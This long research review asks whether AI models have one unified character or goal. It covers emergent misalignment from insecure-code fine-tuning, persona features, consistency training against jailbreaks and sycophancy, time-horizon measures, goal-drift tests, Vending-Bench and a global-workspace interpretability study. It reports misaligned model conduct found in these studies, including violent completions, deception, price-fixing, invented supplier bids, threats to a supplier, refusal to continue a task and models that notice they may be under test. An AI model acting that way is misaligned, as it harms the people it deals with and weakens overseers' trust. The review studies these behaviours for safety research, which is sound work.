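Training on code isn't enough to cause this misalignment, since Betley's team also trained a model on secure code and did not see it. Training on insecure code isn't always enough either, because Marks and colleagues report that if the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training examples, the model learns to write it without becoming broadly misaligned. This method, called inoculation prompting, doesn't always work completely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which it reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted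 prompts could still bring much of the behaviour back.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) has the most extensive controls. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause broad misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a twin of each model on the same prompts with good answers. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data, because otherwise a model trained to write insecure code could count as broadly misaligned for writing malware. The twins showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change.

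### Differences between models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a second copy on secure code, and did this twice with different random seeds. Each model then completed 240 sentences three times. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

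Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code.

| Model | Parameters | Drop, first run | Drop, second run | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both runs |
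| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second run only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second run only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second run only |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect. The original result held up in GPT-4o. Across all 13 models, the effect increased with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). This correlation rose to 0.90 when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on medical data instead.

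If the spread of misalignment reflects shared control over behaviour, larger models have more shared control. But this rests on a few very large models, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect may appear consistently only in models with more than about 200 billion parameters. The threshold looks less sharp in their figures, since Llama's drop of 0.99 in its first run is close to Qwen3-235B's 1.02, although only Qwen's counted as significant. They also cite an earlier comparison of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned.

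The finished DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about twice as many points as its base version, although both have the same number of parameters. More generally, models that scored higher before the training lost more, even after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for size. This may be partly because a model that starts at 9 has further to fall than one that starts at 5. But we would also expect this if post-training ties good behaviour in many areas to one character, so that damage to the character affects all of them.

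None of these experiments compares successive generations of models from one developer. They provide some evidence about size and post-training, but not about whether a 2026 flagship model has a more unified character than its predecessor.

### Why a narrow change might spread

When training a model to write flawed code also changes its advice about friendship, something must connect the two habits. If they were entirely separate, the training would change only the code.

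Marks and colleagues think that the connection is the character. They suggest that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. The strictest version of this treats each example as evidence in a probability calculation. Suppose a network gives a 95% probability to the Assistant being conscientious and 5% to its being malicious. A conscientious programmer slips an unannounced flaw into 1% of answers, and a malicious one into 50%. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is

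(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72.

If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would have been equally likely to write it, and the probability would have stayed at 5%. This explains why the effect of the same code depends so much on the request. Marks and colleagues think the general idea is right but the strict version is somewhat too strong, because post-training also teaches a model new things.

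Researchers have found internal features that behave as this explanation predicts. They use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many components, each active on a recognisable kind of text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other. Marks and colleagues add that the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and found that misalignment training strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those connected with being an assistant. By steering individual features, they produced misaligned answers up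 to 62% of the time in previously aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These interventions are the strongest evidence for shared control, because they change behaviour directly. But the shared control isn't necessarily a simple switch between good and evil, since a single bad character taking over every conversation wouldn't produce the variety of misbehaviour that researchers have found. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could use a model's activations on a question before the training to partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Domingues and colleagues found that two models with the same overall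 rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways. They also report Wang's team's observation that training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led them to recommend harmful things.

The timing also fits poorly with the simplest version of the explanation, in which every flawed program is evidence about the Assistant's character. If that were right, misalignment should grow as the model learns the task. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, but its answers to other questions were still no worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. This suggests that a model can first learn a narrow habit and only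 later change more broadly, though a small change in character might have gone undetected at the early checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule for one task and found no strong run in which the model behaved better at the same training loss. The two results may be compatible, because a model's loss can keep falling after its performance on the task has stopped improving.

Emergent misalignment can also make a model less unified. The altered GPT-4o gave malicious answers 6% of the time and acceptable answers to most questions. A single control can therefore affect a wide range of behaviour and still leave that behaviour inconsistent. The control is also easy to change. A few thousand examples of code were enough to produce the malicious answers, and Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred harmless examples to restore a misaligned model.

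### Rewarding the same behaviour under different prompts

Developers can also deliberately make a model's character more uniform. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) addresses two common failures, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) and answering a harmful question when the user presents it as part of a role-play. In both cases, the model behaves well when the user asks directly.

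Their main method trains the model on its own good answers. They ask a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and record the model's answer. They then add a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user prefers the answer 5, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. For jailbreaks, they keep only harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers when the request is wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which leaves between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The training extends the model's existing behavior to more prompts without teaching it a new rule about what to refuse.

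They tried this on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model at the time. On one set of jailbreaks, the success rate against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but Gemini also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. The method also reduced sycophancy, making all the models more resistant to wrong suggestions without lowering their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

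Irpan and colleagues also tried to make the model's internal processing consistent. For each token t that the two prompts have in common at the end, and for each layer l, they penalised the squared distance

‖h_{t,l}(wrapped) − h_{t,l}(plain)‖²,

where h stands for the activations and those for the plain prompt come from the original model. This worked about as well against sycophancy, but much less well against jailbreaks. Averaged over two sets of attacks on Gemini, the success rate was 38.1% after this training and 5.7% after training on answers. On the other hand, the model still answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 75.5%.

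When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers to plain and wrapped prompts, its behaviour became more uniform, but its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A steadier character in conversation therefore doesn't guarantee that the network handles different situations in the same way internally.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to four new kinds of failure and adds methods that match the network's attention patterns or the activity inside its layers. It argues that some bad behaviour comes from sensitivity to superficial features of a prompt rather than from a stable preference. If so, developers can remove some of the apparent disunity of current models without giving them new aims.

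The method requires someone to decide which features of a prompt are superficial. A model should give the same answer to 2 + 2 whatever the user guesses, but it should change a recipe a lot if the user has a nut allergy. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. They also say the procedure could make a model consistently unsafe if its answers to the plain prompts were unsafe, so they filtered the data.

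### Capability or deliberate training

The evidence on model size is mixed. Training on insecure code changes the behavior of larger models more broadly, which suggests that a single character shapes more of what they do. But Irpan and colleagues cite earlier research in which sycophancy increased with both size and instruction tuning. A larger model might therefore have a character that shapes more of its behavior but also adapts more readily to the user's beliefs.

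Comparisons that hold model size fixed are clearer, and they favour training as the explanation. Consistency training made Gemini much harder to jailbreak without making it larger. Insecure code had broader effects on the finished version of DeepSeek-V3.1 than on its base version. Jhaveri and colleagues cite another example from OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages. The base model already had an internal representation of how good or bad things are, but artificially changing it hardly affected the model's choices. The representation began to influence those choices during preference tuning, which is part of post-training.

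Capability probably still matters, because post-training can only select a character that the network can play. A model that can't keep track of a simple story is unlikely to maintain a subtle personality. But these experiments give no evidence that a more capable model would settle on the Assistant without being trained to.

Developers now work hard on that training. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for an AI system. They also cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave better. Even without such efforts, the growing amount of text about earlier chatbots may give each new model a more definite idea of what an AI assistant is.

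More post-training may not always have the same effect. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling it up will give a network more opportunity to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any persona. They had no sense that this happened during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure it. They think it more likely if developers train models for work unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. The Assistant could then become steadier in conversation even as it accounts for less of the model's behaviour overall.

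## Whether models hold one goal through long tasks

A model can keep the same character through a conversation and still lose track of its goal in a task with hundreds of steps. The length of tasks that models can finish has grown very quickly since 2023. If finishing a long task requires keeping one goal throughout, this growth is evidence that newer models stay unified for longer.

### Time horizons

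METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks, now six times each, with software that lets the model use tools. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

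P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the time a person needs, and k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 0.5, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long a model can run on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

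| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew more than 270-fold in the three years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and METR's evaluation of Mythos Preview. But the estimates depend on METR's choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier models, and left out some of the oldest, such as GPT-3, because they would have needed very different software.

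The first four values in the table date from that January. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve), which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 had been 14.5 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend lines for this reason.

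METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other. It would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. Success therefore requires early and late actions to serve the same goal. But Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth in the length of tasks models can complete to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. A model could improve at all of these without getting better at keeping to one goal.

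### The gap between 50% and 80%

The two horizons together might show how models fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple possibility, that a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing would then halve with each additional h hours:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

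Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are close to what a constant chance of failure would predict. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's estimates of its 50% and 80% horizons on the original tasks as about 55 and 20 minutes, and the predicted 80% horizon is 18 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's results don't fit. Its 50% horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27.

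If Opus 4.5 tended to work well at first and then lose track of its goal, its 80% horizon should be closer to its 50% horizon than it is. For example, if the chance of failure in each hour grew in proportion to the time already spent, the chance of success on a task of length t would be S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)²), where h is the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would then be √0.32, or about 0.57, of its 50% horizon, which comes to about 164 minutes.

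Uneven difficulty explains the gap better. Suppose a model always completes tasks it has the skills for and always fails the others. If it lacks a necessary skill for 20% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, it will have the two horizons METR found for Opus 4.5, even though it keeps the same goal throughout every task.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore depended on the task, not on chance events during the attempt.

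Human time is also an uneven guide to how difficult a task is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the early growth after GPT-4 was less impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

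The flat stretch also makes an 80% horizon of 27 minutes hard to interpret. A model that succeeded at 82% of 3-minute tasks and 79% of 30-minute tasks would have an 80% horizon somewhere between 3 and 30 minutes. If both rates were two points lower, the horizon would drop to 3 minutes, and if both were two points higher, it would be more than 30. Because such small changes in success rate can move the horizon so far, we can't infer much from it about a model's steadiness.

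### Pressure to change goals

A time horizon combines many abilities, so a test of persistence should use easy actions and tempt the model to pursue something else. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had each model manage a simulated investment fund. They gave it one goal, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model bought and sold stocks every quarter, and the two goals required different stocks. It then received news articles and emails from investors that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

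The drift score measures how much less of its budget a model invests according to its goal under pressure than in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each condition.

When the instructions simply told the models to maximise profits, drift after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was to minimise emissions, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their only goal reduced drift in every case, and the reduction was proportionally larger in the more capable models. So the more capable models responded more to whatever they read, including investors' pleas and the developer's instructions.

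Arike and colleagues also told models to pursue profits temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the change in any of 240 runs, including those in which it had pursued profits for 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. All four models drifted more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

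The researchers tested whether the models drifted because their instructions were now so far back in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift fell sharply in nearly every comparison. When they instead filled the model's past replies with random strings, drift was higher, and it tended to be highest in the models that had drifted most before. They conclude that models mainly copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Most of the correlations with earlier drift weren't statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive.

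Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran Flash and Sonnet with and without reasoning mode, and included GPT-4o mini for comparison. They scored what the fund held at each moment, so a model that corrected itself could return to a score of zero.

GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal under 30 quarters of pressure, while the newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. This is the best evidence that newer models hold goals more firmly, because the test and instructions were the same for every model. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5-mini are small models from consecutive generations of one company, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Reasoning mode can't explain the whole improvement either, since Qwen3, Flash and Sonnet kept to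 the goal without it.

The resistance was fragile. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, by which point the model had drifted, and then gave the transcript to a newer model to continue. Qwen3 and Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift. Flash and Sonnet with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. After a longer exercise with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did, while the other models mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

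A model that inherits a drifted portfolio and doesn't correct it may not have lost its goal. A person who took over such a fund might assume that someone had approved the existing investments. GPT-5-mini struggled when the instructions didn't state that the goal applied to stocks the fund already owned, but recovered fully when the instructions said so. Unclear instructions don't explain why other models identified the right goal under the clearer version and still didn't carry it out.

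A second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, makes drift scores harder to interpret. The instructions told models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Pressure to deviate came from messages urging them to treat the sickest first, and from deaths, since each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. Most of the newer models followed their instructions for 45 steps and so got low drift scores. A model firmly committed to saving lives would have scored badly. The test measures how closely a model keeps to its assigned goal, which can conflict with having the same values in every context. The models may also have recognised that the patients were fictional, as Menon and colleagues found some transcripts in which a model noted that it might be in a test.

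### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an earlier and much longer test from the company Andon Labs, does not pressure models to change goals. A model runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and tell a second agent to fill the machine, all of which are simple tasks. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the model sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens at a time and has to keep notes on anything older.

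The table shows results for some of the models over five runs each, and for one person who played once.

| Player | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 |

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better in this group. Gemini 2.0 Pro earned less than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o earned less than GPT-4o mini. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, which fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that error incoherence rises with the number of actions a model takes.

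Many of the failures began with a small mistake about deliveries. A model would try to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was due, find that the goods hadn't arrived, and treat this as a crisis instead of waiting. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, discovered that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily demands for a refund for goods that had arrived, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay.

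These runs are failures of coherence in the ordinary sense, but the models didn't lack persistence. Haiku spent weeks pursuing its refund, a subgoal that made sense only if its false belief about the delivery was true. A low score can therefore come from holding a goal too rigidly as well as from losing it. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger test of this kind, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

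*Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182 over five runs. That record is for the single-agent version, and Andon Labs also runs one in which several agents compete.

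This is a large profit on a starting balance of $500, and a model that stopped trading after a few weeks couldn't have made it. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The two versions of the test are too different for us to calculate an improvement since 2025, and progress on the newer version hasn't been steady. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), show Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of the later Claude Fable 5 at the end of the year.

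Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 also did worse than its predecessors. The earlier models had used deception and sought power to make money. Opus 4.8 took part in price-fixing less often than they did, and Andon Labs found no other conduct of that kind. One possible explanation is that Opus 4.8 applied its ordinary values to business more consistently and earned less as a result. If so, its lower score would be a sign of greater unity. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on a test of drawing floor plans from photographs, where honesty would not lower its score, so it may simply have been less capable in some respects. Opus 5 then set the record while inventing bids from rival suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Vending-Bench's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise the balance, so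 the scores depend in large part on how literally a model takes them.

### Using its full ability for a goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate pursuit of a goal from competence directly. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1 for goal-directedness, even if those abilities are poor. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring blocks should let it reach 18 cm, and the towers it builds average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67.

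To estimate full ability, the researchers tested each skill separately. They asked a model to find the height of one block from measurements that had random errors but could be repeated as often as it liked. They then simulated how well a model with that accuracy should do in the larger task. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes failed, and doing all of this together. All four tasks used at most five blocks.

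Eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each attempted every task 30 times. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead with a poor tower anyway. Text length didn't explain the difference. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but its results still fell short of its ability.

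The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly general trait, at least among tasks with blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest models tested from their companies, scored highest. This hints that newer models are more goal-directed, though all the models tested are now old. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower, although they were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues couldn't score models in reasoning mode, because these models often invented the results of their own actions.

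The definition is an important advance because a model can't score well simply by being good at the task. But the model may have goals other than the assigned one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early for this reason would get a low score, even though it might be following the same preference in everything it does.

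### Notes, tools and the surrounding software

Some of a model's persistence comes from outside the model. The assigned goal usually stays in the instructions at the start of the text, so the model reads it again before every action. In *Vending-Bench*, whenever a model replied without using a tool, the software told it to continue its mission. An agent's plan can also be in its files, just as a plan on a hospital chart lets three different nurses give a patient the same treatment all night.

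METR tries out each new model on a small set of tasks and picks the software that suits it, so some of the growth in its measured time horizons may come from better software or a better match between software and model. Anthropic's experiment with a real shop has the same problem. For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, rewrote the instructions and added tools. The shop did better, but we can't tell how much the newer models contributed.

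Models don't always use the notes they keep. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread one, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing itself may have helped it think. GPT-4o mini used its notes about equally often however much recent text it could see, and it did worse when it could see 60,000 tokens than when it could see 10,000. A full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before.

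Written reasoning seems to matter more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions when they can't write anything out first. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was about three minutes, and horizons of this kind have doubled about once a year since 2019, much more slowly than METR's. The questions came from 43 other benchmarks, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that models connect the steps of a long task more through the text they write and reread than through what the network can do without writing.

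That text can also mislead a model, as it did when models inherited GPT-4o mini's drift. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which models received all the knowledge and plans they needed and only had to carry out the plans. Without reasoning mode, a model that had made errors earlier made more of them at later steps. With reasoning mode, Qwen3's accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn. A model that works out its next step afresh is presumably less likely to copy its last one.

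### A plan of its own or an assigned one

On one reading, these results show models becoming more like agents. To debug a system for the equivalent of two working days, a model has to choose each action for its contribution to a distant result, drop subgoals that no longer help and recover from setbacks. Something in the weights, the notes or both has to keep the model following its plan. Developers train models on the outcomes of long tasks, which should strengthen this ability. Since an agent chooses actions for their expected outcomes, a model with a time horizon of many hours is a better candidate for agency than GPT-4 was.

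The other reading is that models have only become better at pursuing whatever goal someone assigns. Menon and colleagues had models maximise profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original instructions to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept seeking profits, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched. So the models that best resisted pressure from investors were among the quickest to abandon a goal when the instructions changed. If they had adopted profit as a goal of their own, we would expect at least some resistance to the change.

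The two readings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unity. There is fairly good evidence that newer models hold a goal better within a task. None of these experiments shows that a model brings the same goal to different tasks, and the quick switches are evidence against this in the models tested. To look for such a goal, researchers could give one model many long tasks with opposed objectives and check whether its unforced choices, such as how it spends leftover time or money, favor the same goal in all of them. In one small example, when Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini mostly waited for the next day rather than expanding the business or doing anything else of its own.

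If a model acquired a hidden goal, skill at holding assigned goals could still make that hidden goal more dangerous. Arike and colleagues note that a deceptive model poses more risk the longer it can keep up the deception, and Menon and colleagues add that an agent that resists goal drift may also be harder to correct.

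## Whether processing inside a model is shared or divided

A model that keeps to one goal for hours could be using processing that the whole network shares, or many separate mechanisms that each respond to the same instructions. Its actions would look the same either way, so researchers have to examine its activations or its written reasoning. Two 2026 studies that did this seem to disagree. One found something like a common channel inside Claude models, while the other found something like an argument between several people in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

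### A shared channel inside Claude

According to global workspace theory, a proposal from neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processors can use it at once. For example, you don't notice the muscles that keep you upright, but once you notice that your train leaves at six, you can say so, work out when to leave home and decide to skip dinner.

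In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's models. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated the key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

They started from what a model could put into words. A small change to the activations in a middle layer affects the later layers, and so changes how likely the model is to produce each token, now or further on. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged this effect over a thousand passages of text:

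J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. They combined J_ℓ with the network's table for turning final activations into token scores, which gave them one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activations along the "spider" direction make the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Because of the averaging, the direction reflects what the model could say in many contexts and not what it happens to say in one.

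This tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is everything you can make by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most.

### Swapping one concept for another

The main test swaps two concepts inside the network. If the activations measure 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the swap makes them 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The J-lens found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When "spider" was swapped with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time.

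A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. With other countries, months, animals and numbers, an ordinary swap worked in 76 of 192 trials and a double-strength swap worked in 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Swaps of number words failed especially often, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

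The J-space holds a small part of what the network represents about a concept, but that part has most of the effect on reasoning. The researchers built representations of the unspoken concepts in 90 prompts without using the J-lens, then split each one into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed the answer as intended 28% of the time, and 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed.

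Some of the J-space's apparent importance comes from how the researchers defined it. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, so those directions are bound to affect what a model says, as the researchers acknowledge. They also found that later layers amplify these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but we would expect some amplification of directions chosen for their effect on later layers. The country swaps are better evidence, because a direction chosen for its effect on the word "China" needn't also change the answer to a question about language.

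### What bypasses the channel

Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model therefore had at least two usable records of the language, and changing one didn't change the other.

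Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token had similarly uneven effects. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a review was positive. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the directions across enough layers. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have held.

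The channel is also narrow. About 25 directions are typically active at once, but many of them overlap in meaning. According to thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*, Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist who helped develop the workspace theory, puts the number of distinct concepts at perhaps six. When the model read a list of unrelated words, Gurnee and colleagues similarly found only about six of them in the J-space at any point.

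### What the workspace finding does not claim

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they don't claim to have found the full architecture of the brain's workspace in Claude. They didn't identify isolated processors that compete for access to the workspace, and information in a transformer passes through the layers once per token, with no loops back to earlier layers. They also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space entirely, and that the J-lens misses concepts with no single-token name.

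The newsletter essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, that experiments on language models are very hard to control, and that this one seems unlikely ever to be peer reviewed. The first objection would be serious if the J-space were offered as a test for consciousness, but the narrower claim about shared information is falsifiable. The swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers could have failed every time, and at ordinary strength they failed more often than they worked.

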